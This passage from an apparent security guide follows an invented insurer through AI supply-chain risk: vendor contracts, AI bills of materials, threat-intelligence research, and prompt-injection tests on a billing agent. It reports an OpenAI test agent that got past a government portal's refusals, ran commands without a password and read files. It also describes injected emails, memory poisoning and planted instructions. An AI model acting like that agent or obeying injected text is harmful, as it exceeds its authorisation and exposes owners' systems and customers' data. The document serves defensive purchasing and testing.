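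Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) gives engineers the most direct way to match a risk to a control. Google introduced it in 2023 as a public version of its internal framework. Google (2025) describes a map that divides an AI system into data, infrastructure, model and application, shows where 15 risks arise, and matches each to controls. The risks include insecure model output, and the controls include checks on what enters and leaves the model. Google also offers a self-assessment that produces a risk report for managers to discuss with their technical staff.

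SAIF doesn't depend on any one product, but customers asked for more detailed instructions. *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud* (Curry and Chuvakin, 2025) introduces a technical guide to applying it on Google Cloud. A company that uses another cloud would have to find the equivalent settings itself.

A small company doesn't need all three. Calder uses NIST's outcomes for its records because its auditors already know them, and consults OWASP's list when it gives an agent new powers.

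### What the rules are worth

Before approving the rules, Calder's chief estimates what they would save. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Before March, the chief put the yearly chance of a $2 million loss through stolen keys at 2%. Multiplying the chance by the size of the loss gave an expected loss of $40,000 a year. After the LiteLLM attack, the chief raised the estimated chance to 5%, which brought the expected loss to $100,000 a year, an increase of $60,000.

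The three rules would cost $35,000 a year, mostly in staff time. If they brought the chance back down to 2%, Calder would gain $25,000 a year on average. But each part of the estimate could be wrong:

| If this is true instead | Expected loss avoided | Gain or loss after costs |
|---|---|---|
| The original estimate is right | $60,000 | +$25,000 |
| The chance rose only to 3% | $20,000 | −$15,000 |
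| The chance rose to 8% | $120,000 | +$85,000 |
| A theft would cost $500,000, not $2 million | $15,000 | −$20,000 |
| The rules remove only half of the increase | $30,000 | −$5,000 |

The rules pay for themselves if they reduce the yearly chance of the loss by at least 1.75 percentage points ($35,000 ÷ $2 million). Calder can't learn from any threat report whether its own chance is 3% or 5%, so a precise-looking total can make the board overconfident.

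Looking at each rule separately is more helpful. The chief divides the three-point reduction among them:

- **Approved versions** cost $10,000 and reduce the chance by 2 points, which is worth $40,000.
- **The gateway list** costs $5,000 and reduces it by 0.25 points, which is worth $5,000.
- **Separate, short-lived keys** cost $20,000 and reduce it by 0.75 points, which is worth $15,000.

The first rule is worth its cost even if the chief has overestimated the danger. If the chance had risen by only one percentage point, and the rule removed the same two-thirds of the increase, it would still prevent about $13,300 in expected losses at a cost of $10,000. The gateway list only breaks even, but the other rules depend on it.

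The rule on keys costs more than it saves because old applications must be rebuilt to use keys that expire after an hour. The chief limits that requirement to applications that handle customer data and gives the rest separate 30-day keys. This version costs $8,000 and keeps 0.6 points of the reduction, worth $12,000. The three rules now cost $23,000 and avoid $57,000 in expected losses, a net gain of $34,000.

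Expected loss is an average. In most years Calder will lose nothing, but in a bad year it could lose $2 million. A company that could not survive such a loss might sensibly spend more than the calculation supports, for the same reason that people buy insurance.

### The October attack as a test

On 21 October 2026, shortly before the planned review, an attacker publishes another malicious version of LiteLLM. Calder's build systems refuse to install it because it isn't on the approved list. The security team finds every gateway in ten minutes, which took two days in March.

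One gateway has the malware anyway. It runs from LiteLLM's official Docker image and updated automatically during the two and a half hours when that image was malicious. The rule on approved versions covers packages but not images. Nobody had noticed the gap, partly because the official image had been safe in March.

The gateway serves one application, so the team disconnects it, cancels that application's keys and leaves the other applications running. At the review, the chief extends the rule to Docker images and keeps the rule on keys. If the team had checked only whether engineers were following the original rule, it would have found that they were, and the rule still wouldn't cover Docker images.

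The rule's three-day wait is dangerous if the security team is slow to approve urgent fixes, so the review should also measure that delay. The chief asks for the time between the release of each urgent fix and its installation, and will shorten the wait if that time regularly exceeds a day.

### Does threat intelligence improve decisions?

Research on real companies gives mixed support for paying for threat intelligence. Bouwman and colleagues compared indicators of compromise from two leading vendors between 2013 and 2018. Such services cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 attack groups, yet on average only 2.5% to 4.0% of their indicators for those groups appeared in both feeds. When both listed an indicator, one vendor listed it more than a month after the other on average, based on only 44 indicators.

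A hypothetical case shows why such a small overlap is worrying. Two vendors each list 1,000 addresses used by one group, and 77 appear on both lists, which is 4% of all the addresses listed. If the vendors found their addresses independently, each probably knew about 7.7% of the addresses the group used, so the group used around 13,000 and each vendor missed more than nine in ten. The true total could be lower if the vendors were watching different regions or industries, because their lists would then overlap less. Either way, the group may still have targeted a company that finds no match in its logs.

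Other studies of these feeds agree in part. *Reading the Tea leaves* (2019) examines a broad range of public and commercial feeds and reports significant limitations in using them for their stated purposes. Bouwman and Le Pochat, in *Helping hands*, found a more encouraging result in a large sharing community. Existing defences already covered 58.4% of the malicious domains when the community added them to its list, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19. Sharing may therefore be most useful when a threat is new. That would favour sharing information about AI attacks, though neither study tested this.

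Paid threat intelligence gives customers context as well as lists of addresses. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 professionals, all of whom valued that context. Thirteen used the intelligence to detect attacks on their networks, and five used it for business decisions, such as which controls to invest in. The interviewees cared less about missing attacks than about wasting analysts' time, and one said a commercial source had "negative value" because most of its alarms were false.

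One bank compared four vendors by asking them about an attacker it had already observed. One vendor knew nothing, another was wrong and two were right. After repeating the test a few times, the bank kept those two.

Few companies seem to measure the value of their intelligence so directly. According to the SANS Institute's *SANS 2024 CTI Survey* (2024), 36% measured the effectiveness of their programmes, and the figure rose to 55% in 2025. For 2026, SANS reports that 49% gather no systematic feedback on effectiveness. Intel 471, which sells threat intelligence and helped sponsor the survey, gives 51% for the same result in *Making the Business Case for Your CTI Budget* (2026). The two figures add up to 100%, so one of them is probably the share of companies that do gather feedback, but the share that don't is about half either way.

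None of these studies shows that companies with threat intelligence suffer fewer breaches. A simple comparison would be misleading, because banks and other frequent targets buy more threat intelligence than companies that attackers ignore, and they might have more breaches even if it helped them.

A company can still measure whether intelligence changes its own decisions. One analyst told Bouwman and colleagues that he asks his coworkers whether a report was useful and helped them decide. Calder could go further by writing down its plans before reading each finding, then checking whether the finding changed them. If it tested 60 findings in a year at three hours each, and nine changed a plan, each change would have taken 20 hours of work. The chief could then judge whether those nine changes were worth the time and identify which sources had produced none of them.

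### Would basic controls do more?

Some security professionals argue that companies should spend less time on new reports and more on basic controls, such as patching software and limiting access. The experience of Microsoft's red team partly supports this argument, because the team succeeds mostly by exploiting excessive access, which a company could reduce without reading reports about AI.

NIST's draft also supports the argument, as it uses the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply" where AI adds nothing specific to an outcome. In the supply chain section, the phrase appears for seven of the ten outcomes when the aim is to secure AI systems, and for all ten when the aim is to resist attackers who use AI. NIST gives the example of encryption, which protects a model's weights in the same way as other stored data.

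Calder's three rules are also ordinary security practice. A company that already followed them thoroughly would have needed little from the LiteLLM reports except the names of the malicious versions.

But people who commented on NIST's draft warned that "standard cybersecurity practices" could hide differences between AI and other software, such as prompt attacks and risks from training data. Microsoft's red team bypassed human approval by planting a false policy in an agent's memory. A conventional list of basic controls would probably not have led anyone to check the memory.

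Reports also help a company decide which basic control to apply first, and where. Calder had thousands of software packages in March, and its general update policy didn't prioritize the gateway. The LiteLLM attack gave Calder a reason to start there, because that package could read the keys for every model provider.

Security leaders should weigh basic controls against responses to new findings when deciding how to spend the same money. Calder's chief saved the company $12,000 by limiting the hourly keys to applications with customer data. Spending that money to extend the keys to the remaining applications would avoid another $3,000 in expected losses. The head of IT could instead use it to add a second login step to old contractor accounts. The chief estimates that this would reduce the yearly chance of a $2 million loss by one percentage point, which lowers expected losses by $20,000 a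 year. The contractor accounts should come first, even though no recent report mentions them.

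## What should a buyer ask before signing?

Calder Insurance can decide which version of LiteLLM its own programmers install, but not which version a supplier runs on its servers. If Calder buys an AI agent, the supplier chooses the packages, tools and models, and may change them later. Calder has the best chance of finding out what they are, and getting a say in the changes, before it signs the contract, while the supplier still wants the sale.

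### From reported attacks to contract terms

OX Security ended its study of MCP servers, packages and skills with three questions for security teams, as reported by Infosecurity Magazine: Who controls the tools our agents connect to? Can we verify the code those tools run? Will we know when that code changes?

To answer the first question, a buyer needs to know the publisher's name and where each tool comes from. To answer the second, the buyer can check file hashes if the tool runs on the buyer's own machines. If the publisher hosts the tool, an outside inspector could compare the source code with the running program, but the result might be out of date a day later. The answer to the third question then depends almost entirely on the publisher's honesty.

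A buyer can ask these questions without buying OX Security's products. The table adds five more based on other attacks reported in 2025 and 2026.

| Finding | Question | Evidence that would answer it | Contract term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious MCP servers from unknown publishers | Who controls the tools the agent connects to? | A list of tools, with each publisher's legal name and the place where the tool runs | The supplier adds no tool or publisher without our written consent |
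| Tools that run where customers can't see the code | Can we verify the code? | File hashes for local tools, an outside inspection for hosted ones | We may commission an inspection once a year |
| Harmless components that turn malicious | Will we know when the code changes? | The supplier's notices of its last three changes | 14 days' notice, or same-day notice for urgent security fixes |
| Poisoned packages, such as LiteLLM | What is in the product? | An AI bill of materials, and a timed search for one package | A new bill of materials with every version |
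| Hidden instructions in emails | What could the agent do if it obeyed an attacker? | A list of its permissions, and our own test | The supplier may not widen the permissions |
| Stolen access keys | How fast can you cancel our key? | A demonstration with a test key | Cancellation within an hour, and the supplier pays for use of keys it lost |
| Conversations secretly forwarded to another AI company | Who receives our data? | A diagram of data flows that names every company | No new recipient, and no training on our data, without consent |
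| Victims who learn of a breach months later | When will you tell us? | Notices from past incidents | Notice within 24 hours of suspecting a breach, and logs kept for a year |

The wording of the last term affects how soon a buyer learns of an incident. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. Vuksan reports that Services Australia, which runs the portal, learned of it on 10 September. A contract that requires notice only once the supplier has "confirmed" an incident could leave a buyer waiting just as long.

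A good term describes something the buyer can check, such as a promise to cancel a key within an hour, which Calder can time. If a supplier promises only "industry-standard security", the two sides may never agree on whether it broke the promise.

A company of 800 people probably can't get a large AI developer to rewrite its standard contract. It may have more success with the smaller firm that sells the finished agent. If neither will agree to a term, Calder has to either reduce the risk itself by giving the agent less access or look for another product.

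### The AI bill of materials

An AI bill of materials lists the components of an AI system, with their versions and origins. It extends the software bill of materials, which many companies use for ordinary programs. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published 50 suggested fields in seven groups. One group describes the list itself, and the others cover the whole system, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, count 48 fields.

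Some invented entries for a customer-service agent show what a buyer can learn from the list and what it still can't tell.

| Field | Entry | What the buyer still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| System components | A language model, the LiteLLM gateway and its version, a customer database | Whether the supplier has set them up safely |
| System data flow | Bill amounts go to an online currency converter | What the converter's server does with them |
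| Model hash value | Unknown | Whether the developer has changed the model |
| Dataset provenance | Two years of support conversations, bought from another company | Whether anyone tampered with the examples |
| Security controls | Filters against prompt injection | How often the filters fail |

If the supplier uses a model that runs on the developer's servers, "unknown" is the correct entry for the model's hash, because the supplier never has the model file and so can't calculate its hash.

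Suppliers usually deliver the list in SPDX (from the Linux Foundation) or CycloneDX (from OWASP). Software can read both formats, and both have begun to add fields for models and datasets. When someone poisons a package, a buyer who has these lists can search them for the package's name and version in minutes, instead of writing to each supplier and waiting for a reply.

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written with agencies from more than a dozen countries, gives advice that a buyer can turn into contract terms. Buyers should accept any widely used SBOM format. The supplier should issue a new SBOM with each version of the software and include the packages that other packages depend on. Where information is missing, the supplier should say whether it doesn't know or is withholding it, and should explain any withholding. A supplier that marks half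 its components "unknown" may not understand its own product. CISA says a buyer may treat an SBOM as incomplete if essential data is missing.

The list has four weaknesses that matter for agents.

- **Hosted tools:** The list can name the currency converter but can't show the code behind it. CISA also points out that cloud software changes so often that a new list each time could overwhelm both sides.
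- **Plain text:** CISA allows suppliers to leave out files that contain no code. A malicious agent skill may be nothing but text, so the buyer should ask specifically for skills, standing instructions and tool descriptions.
- **Autonomy:** The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered a field for how much a system may decide by itself, and left it out. An agent that drafts refunds and one that pays them could therefore have almost the same list.
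- **Accuracy:** A digital signature shows who issued the list and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the list is complete, although scanning tools can find some missing components in software that the buyer holds.

A buyer whose contract requires only "an AI bill of materials" may get very little, because nobody has settled what one must contain. Friedman and Leiserson argue that the G7 fields can't serve as a minimum, since the working group calls them "not mandatory" and some, such as security controls, are open-ended. They also warn that buyers who demand AI bills of materials before there is an agreed standard could push suppliers into collecting data of little use. Calder can avoid both problems by naming the fields it will search, such as component names, versions, producers, hashes and data flows, and leaving out performance figures.

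European law gives suppliers a reason to prepare this information anyway. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of digital products to include a software bill of materials in their technical documentation. Annex IV of the AI Act calls for documentation of a system's components and training data, though the Act doesn't require an AI bill of materials. The G7 fields may help companies meet some of these requirements once they take effect, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026).

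### How much is an answer worth?

Suppose a supplier claims that its agent never shows one customer's bill to another. Calder could have four kinds of evidence for this, from weakest to strongest:

1. **The supplier's statement.** Someone ticks "yes" on a form. That person may work in sales and may never have seen the product's settings.
2. **A document.** A design plan shows that the billing system checks who the customer is before it releases a record. Calder's staff can look for gaps in the plan, but the product may not follow it.
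3. **An independent test.** An outside laboratory tries to get hold of another customer's bill and reports what it tried, on which version, and what worked. Calder should check who chose the tests and whether the laboratory used the same settings that Calder will use.
4. **Calder's own test.** Calder's staff try the same thing with invented customers and Calder's own settings.

The order changes for claims about the supplier's own premises. Calder can't test how the supplier stores its keys or whether its staff read alerts at night, so an independent audit would be the best evidence Calder could get.

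A certificate's value depends on what it covers. Vuksan says that AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, has a supplier-vetting requirement that extends only to the model provider, and that it treats scanning model files for malicious code as a supplementary measure. His company sells that kind of scanning, but a buyer can check his claim against the standard. If he is right, an agent could be certified even if nobody had vetted the publishers of the tools it uses, such as a currency converter.

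### Questionnaires and public buying rules

Standard questionnaires mostly collect the weakest kind of evidence. Many cloud suppliers already fill in one from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The Alliance's *Cloud Controls Matrix and CAIQ v4* (2024) describes it as a set of yes/no questions. The AI version, the Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026), adds a section where suppliers justify their answers and provide evidence. Buyers should insist that suppliers complete that section.

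The AI questionnaire has 320 questions, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). It accompanies a catalogue of 247 security controls in 18 areas, including a new area for protecting models. At five minutes a question, a supplier would need almost 27 hours to complete the questionnaire. Calder could accept a copy that the supplier has already completed for someone else, and spend its time getting documents and demonstrations for the eight questions in the first table.

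The catalogue also separates roles such as model provider, application provider and customer. This helps when one company sells an agent that uses another's model, because each may assume the other filters malicious emails. Calder should ask both companies which checks they perform.

NIST's guide to supply-chain risk, SP 800-161, is older and doesn't focus on AI. It recommends that buyers put security requirements into contracts and have suppliers pass them on to their own subcontractors. That advice suits agents well, because a tool's publisher may have a contract with the supplier but not with the buyer.

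Private companies can also borrow from government buying rules. In April 2025, the White House budget office told US agencies to bar AI suppliers from using non-public agency data to train commercial models without the agency's explicit consent. Calder's term on training sets a similar limit.

### What the Illinois audits will cover

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large developers of the most advanced AI models to hire an outside auditor every year. The governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and it is the first US state law to require such audits, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Cooley (2026), another law firm, sees a wider move from requiring companies to document how they manage AI risks to requiring them to show that their processes work.

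Calder's supplier is probably too small for the law to cover. An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The developer of the model inside the agent may well meet both thresholds.

The auditor will check whether the developer follows its own published plan for catastrophic risks. In the earlier text, these are risks that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The plan must also cover how the developer protects unreleased models from theft and responds to serious safety incidents. The audit could show a buyer how disciplined the developer is, but it wouldn't show whether a customer-service agent leaks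 customers' bills.

Under the earlier text's strong independence rules, the auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the result. Developers must publish the report but may black out trade secrets and security details. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for repeat violations, but a buyer who suffered a loss would still need a claim under its own contract. If Calder signs a three-year contract now, it could require the supplier to forward each audit of the underlying model and reserve the right to leave if the auditor finds a serious failing that the developer doesn't fix.

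Other audits may follow. A draft federal bill would have the government license auditors for large developers, and Virginia has told officials to study a similar scheme, but neither requires an audit yet.

### Reading a developer's own threat report

A buyer can't tell which AI developer is safer by counting the misuse cases each has published. Suppose that in one year 1,000 people misuse developer A's models, and A catches 200 of them and publishes ten cases. Only 200 people misuse developer B's models, and B catches 150 of them and publishes thirty cases. B has a fifth as many misusers and catches 75% of them, compared with A's 20%, but a buyer who counted published cases would judge B three times worse.

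The buyer sees only the reported figures of ten and thirty. A higher figure could mean that the developer has more misuse, detects it better or is more willing to disclose it. A developer that publishes nothing may not have caught anyone.

How the developers handled similar cases is a better basis for comparison:

- **Who noticed first?** A developer that found the misuse itself probably has better monitoring than one that heard about it from a victim.
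- **How long did the misuse last?** The buyer should compare the three-week use of a stolen key in Anthropic's September report only with other thefts of keys, because a spy who makes a few careful requests is harder to notice than a scammer who makes thousands.
- **Did the developer warn the people affected?** A company whose key a thief is using needs to know before the bill arrives.
- **Can outsiders check the account?** OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic has begun to publish indicators of compromise.
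- **Does the developer correct its mistakes?** Anthropic fixed its claim about "thousands of requests per second" within a day.
- **What changed afterwards?** Anthropic says it turns its findings into better safeguards, so a buyer can ask for an example that affects the product it is buying.

Monitoring can also expose the buyer's conversations to the developer's investigators. Calder should ask which conversations they may read, and for what reasons. If it negotiates a contract that bars them from reading any, the developer is less likely to notice a stolen key.

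These reports mostly cover people who misuse a model to attack others. They contain little about how well an agent resists a malicious email from a customer, so Calder needs a test to find out.

### An agent with access to email and billing

In November 2026, Calder considers buying an agent that reads customers' emails, looks up their bills, writes replies and pays refunds. Before Calder contacts the supplier, its security chief writes down which decision each answer would lead to.

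| Question | Approve | Approve with limits | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which bills can the agent open? | Only those of the customer who wrote | All of them, but Calder can restrict this | All of them, and Calder can't restrict this |
| What stops a wrong refund? | A fixed rule in the billing system | The model's judgement, but Calder can add a rule | Only the model's judgement |
| Who runs its tools? | The supplier, which names every component | Another company, but Calder can switch the tool off | The supplier won't say |
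| Will Calder know about changes? | Yes, 14 days ahead | Yes, on the same day | No |
| When will the supplier report a breach? | Within 24 hours of suspecting it | Within 72 hours of suspecting it | It makes no commitment |

One answer in the last column is reason enough not to sign unless the supplier changes it. A perfect bill of materials wouldn't make up for an agent that can open every customer's bill and that nobody can restrict.

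The supplier's answers are mixed. The agent's key gives it access to the bills of all 60,000 customers, but Calder can narrow that access. The model decides on refunds, and Calder can add its own rules. The agent uses another company's currency converter, which Calder can switch off. The supplier agrees to give 14 days' notice of changes and to report a suspected breach within 24 hours.

Calder's staff then set up a copy of the agent with invented customers and send it 40 emails that contain hidden instructions to reveal somebody else's bill. Two of them work, which is 5%. An attacker can keep trying, though. If each email had an independent 5% chance, the probability that at least one of 50 would succeed is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Even if none of the 40 had worked, the true success rate could still have been as high as 7%, at 95% confidence. Calder therefore can't rely on the model to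 refuse, and sets limits outside it:

- The billing system gives the agent only the bills linked to the sender's registered address, and replies can go only to that address. Someone who fakes a customer's address gets nothing, because the reply goes to the real customer.
- Refunds go only to the account that made the original payment. The agent can pay up to $50 at a time and $1,000 a day, and a person approves anything above that.
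- The currency converter stays off, since Calder bills in only one currency.

The staff send the same 40 emails again. Two still cause the model to request another customer's bill, but the billing system blocks the request. If an attacker tricked the agent into paying refunds and nobody noticed for three days, Calder would pay out at most $3,000, all of it to its own customers. The limits don't help a customer if a thief has taken over their mailbox, because the thief can read whatever the agent sends there.

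The chief approves the purchase with these limits. The chief would have refused the purchase if the supplier couldn't restrict the agent's access to bills, however good the other answers were. If the product had come with the two billing rules and no outside converter, it would have needed no extra limits. Calder writes the permissions into the contract. It also records the version it tested, that version's bill of materials and the results of both rounds of emails, so that it can repeat the test when the supplier announces a change.

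## When should a new report reopen the review of a vendor?

Calder tested one version of the billing agent in November 2026. If it reviews the supplier once a year, the next review will be in November 2027, whatever happens to the supplier in between.

### Three hours, 34 hours and three weeks

The break-ins that Anthropic attributes to suspected members of the ShinyHunters extortion group were much faster. In one, the intruders entered a software-as-a-service company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also copied more than 2,100 sets of Microsoft login tokens from over 40 corporate tenants in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work. Suspected members also carried out the three-hour takeover of a cloud environment, which began with one stolen developer token.

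The AI key that an attacker used for about three weeks also came from these break-ins. The victim had entrusted it to a software supplier, and the attacker used it to break into a French retail chain.

No review could have stopped the three-hour attack. Only limits already in place, such as a token with narrower access, could have reduced the damage. The stolen key was misused for three weeks, which is long enough for somebody to notice, but a yearly review would probably miss it. If the misuse started on a random day, the review would have only about a 6% chance of falling within those three weeks (21 ÷ 365).

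Replacing the stolen key may not end the problem either. Anthropic found that the intruders created new keys and logins inside victims' systems so they could get back in after the victims cancelled the old ones. A customer whose supplier has had a breach should look for accounts that nobody remembers creating.

Anthropic doesn't name the software company, so customers couldn't have looked for it in their lists of suppliers. But the report describes how the attackers worked, which is enough to reopen a review if a supplier has the same weakness.

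### Four triggers

Calder uses its yearly review for problems that develop slowly, such as permissions nobody uses any more. It reopens a review early for any of four reasons. The last column of the table matters as much as the others, because a team that reopens a review for every headline will soon stop reading the answers.

| Trigger | Reopen the review if | Leave it closed if |
|---|---|---|
| A named supplier or component | A report names the supplier, or software that may be in its product | The supplier can't have run the affected version |
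| A technique that fits the supplier's design | The product has every feature the attack needs | The product has only some of them |
| A change of model, tool or ownership | The product now behaves differently, or answers to someone else | An update leaves the model, tools and permissions alone |
| A threat to availability | Someone who can cut off the service gives a date or disputes the contract | A rumour has no date and no source |

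The second trigger takes the most judgement to apply. A Russian-speaking criminal that Anthropic calls GTG-50020 planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system, which then gave the attacker the vendor's keys for several AI providers. The attacker then used the same servers to try similar methods on about thirty AI companies in about four days, with small changes for each. The attacker wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it.

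Calder's supplier could have been one of the thirty without appearing in any report. The analyst therefore writes down that the attack needs a system that reads text from strangers, holds valuable keys and can send data out. Calder already knows that the billing agent reads strangers' emails, but it has to ask the supplier whether the same system holds keys for other customers or AI providers.

A change of model is easier to spot if it breaks something. OpenAI will remove GPT-5 and o3 from its API, the connection that other companies' software uses, on 11 December 2026, after six months' notice. Programs that still request those models will get an error, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). Google will instead redirect requests for two Gemini 2.5 models to newer models from 1 December, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026).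 A vendor's product that uses one of the old models would keep working, but with a model that the vendor's customers had never tested.

After such a change, Calder should repeat its test of 40 malicious emails to confirm that the billing system still blocks the requests. Two of the emails fooled the old model. If four fooled the new one, the difference could easily be chance, so the test is a poor way to rank the models.

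### The Cursor cut-off

A change of ownership can threaten the availability of models through a vendor, as it did with Cursor, a programming tool that offers models from several developers. SpaceX announced in June 2026 that it would buy the company and completed the $60 billion purchase on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November.

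OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of control. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service, because other companies owned by Elon Musk had broken contracts. It gave the longest notice the contract allowed, 76 days, and said Cursor would get no new models in the meantime.

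A customer that reopened its review in June would have had about five months to prepare instead of 76 days. At that point, it would have been useful to ask which of Cursor's suppliers could leave if the company's ownership changed.

Cursor's customers also needed to know how much they relied on OpenAI. Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell said that OpenAI's models handled about 5% of user traffic, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). That is an average over all of Cursor's users, so a company whose programmers used only OpenAI's models would have lost every model they used in Cursor.

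Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) lists three ways for customers to prepare. They could connect their own OpenAI key, install OpenAI's programming extension or switch to another developer's model. Connecting their own key would have restored chat and agent requests, but not autocomplete or background agents. It would also have added another key that could be stolen, so this workaround needed its own security check.

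On 12 November, OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December, it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. Cursor, which SpaceX has renamed, now carries all of OpenAI's GPT-6 models, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). The agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs, but the companies have given few details.

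A company that replaced Cursor in September therefore made a switch it didn't need. But waiting was safe only for companies that could switch quickly. A company that needed three weeks had to start by 22 October, when the cut-off was still officially going ahead, while one that needed only a day could have waited until 11 November and then wouldn't have had to switch at all. Testing a second model in advance is an easy way to shorten the switch.

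The security company Kaspersky predicts that new rules in the countries where developers build the most popular models could restrict their use abroad, IT-Online reports. If that happened, a tested second model would help, as it would in a commercial dispute, but only if it came from a different country.

### What a notice clause could have changed for Medicare

Calder's contract requires notice within 24 hours of suspecting a breach. The Australian Medicare portal case is a useful test of how much such a clause can achieve.

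On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), OpenAI was running an internal test in which an agent researched medical spending. After the portal refused some of its requests, the agent found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without a password. It read parts of program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records.

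OpenAI discovered this only because it began a wider search for misbehaving agents after the July attacks on Hugging Face and others, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The search covered billions of agent runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened next, based on emails and texts that the government released in November.

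| Stage | Time taken | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's internal record of it, made by 12 August | Up to 54 days | Closer monitoring by OpenAI, or alerts on the server |
| From that record to OpenAI's email on 10 September | At least 29 days | A duty to report a suspected breach |
| From the email's arrival until the agency's staff saw it | Almost 36 hours | A named contact and a phone call |
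| From the email's arrival until the prime minister's office knew | 9 days | The government's own rules for passing on warnings |

A clause like Calder's would have changed only the second stage. If OpenAI had reported the incident within a day of recording it, Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, would have heard at least four weeks sooner. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI told the government it had spent that time "validating and investigating the facts". A clause triggered by suspicion would have required a short, incomplete warning first and the details later. The agency could have used that time, since its staff took until 15 September to confirm the flaw themselves.

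The clause could not have helped in the first 54 days, because OpenAI didn't yet know about the break-in. A buyer can partly fill this gap by requiring the supplier to look for such incidents, for example by checking its agents' outgoing connections every week. Even then, the supplier could miss one bad run among billions. An alert for new files on the victim's server might also have revealed the break-in the same day.

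A notice clause protects only the companies that sign it. If somebody else's agent breaks into an organisation's website, that organisation may have no contract with the agent's developer, so any duty to warn it would have to come from the law.

Prime minister Anthony Albanese objected to both the delay and the way OpenAI had sent the warning. OpenAI had sent it to a mailbox for security tips from the public, which the agency's staff checked once a day. Calder therefore exchanges names and phone numbers with each important supplier and tests those contacts twice a year.

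### One morning in January

In this invented example, the billing agent has been answering Calder's customers for a month. At 8.10 one morning in January 2027, the analyst reads that someone has published a malicious version of PageLift, a package that extracts text from email attachments. Version 4.2.1 appeared the previous afternoon and copies any keys it can find. The security company that discovered it has published the file's hash.

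The analyst searches the bills of materials from Calder's 40 suppliers. Only the billing agent's list includes PageLift. That list shows version 4.2.0, which is safe, but the supplier may have updated the package since. Three other suppliers have never provided a list, so Calder can't rule them out.

Next, the team makes the checks that need nobody's reply:

1. Has the agent opened the bills of customers who hadn't written to Calder?
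2. Has anyone used the agent's key from an address that doesn't belong to the supplier?
3. Has anyone created a new key or account since the previous afternoon?

By 8.50, all three answers are no. That is reassuring about Calder's own systems, but the malware could have copied emails on the supplier's servers without leaving a trace at Calder.

At 8.55, the analyst phones the billing agent's supplier and follows up with an email:

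> Has PageLift 4.2.1 run in any system that handles our data or holds our keys? Please answer yes, no or don't know. If yes, between what times did it run, and what could it read? If you don't know, when will you? We will suspend the agent at noon unless your answer shows we don't need to.

The other three suppliers get the same questions, with deadlines that depend on what their products can access. Asking about one specific version lets a supplier answer from its build records, whereas "Are you affected by the PageLift incident?" would invite a vague reply.

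Calder will act at noon if it has no answer by then. The chief set that deadline by comparing the cost of waiting with the cost of suspending the agent. The agent handles 300 emails a day. Staff would need about four minutes for each, or 20 hours, which costs $800 at $40 an hour. The chief estimates that a theft of customers' bills would cost $200,000. Suspending the agent for a day is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that theft by at least 0.4 percentage points ($800 ÷ $200,000).

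While it waits, Calder can restrict the agent, which is less disruptive than suspending it. The limits it set at purchase protect against a model that an email has tricked, but not against malware in the supplier's software. The billing system relies on that software to identify which customer has written, so the malware could pass off a message as coming from any customer. At 9.00, the chief cuts off the agent's access to bills and refunds but lets it keep drafting answers to general questions.

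The supplier replies at 11.40 that version 4.2.1 ran from 4pm until 7am in the system that reads attachments, where it could read Calder's key. The chief now has four choices.

| Response | When it fits | What it means for the billing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | The component never ran, and Calder's own checks are clean | The agent keeps working, and staff repeat the checks daily for a week |
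| Restrict | The component may have run, but nobody has found any misuse | The agent loses access to bills and refunds |
| Suspend | The component could read Calder's key or data, or the supplier misses the deadline | Calder cancels the key, and staff answer every email |
| Leave | The supplier hid the problem, can't fix it or lets it happen again | Calder moves to another product and has its data deleted |

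The chief suspends the agent and cancels the key. The team checks the billing records again from 4pm and finds nothing wrong. Two days later, the supplier delivers a clean version with a new bill of materials. Calder repeats its 40 emails, issues a new key and switches the agent back on.

Leaving the vendor would have been a poor response to the first warning. Switching can take weeks, during which the company must either keep using the old product or have staff do all of its work, and a new vendor might use PageLift too.

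### Suppliers' suppliers

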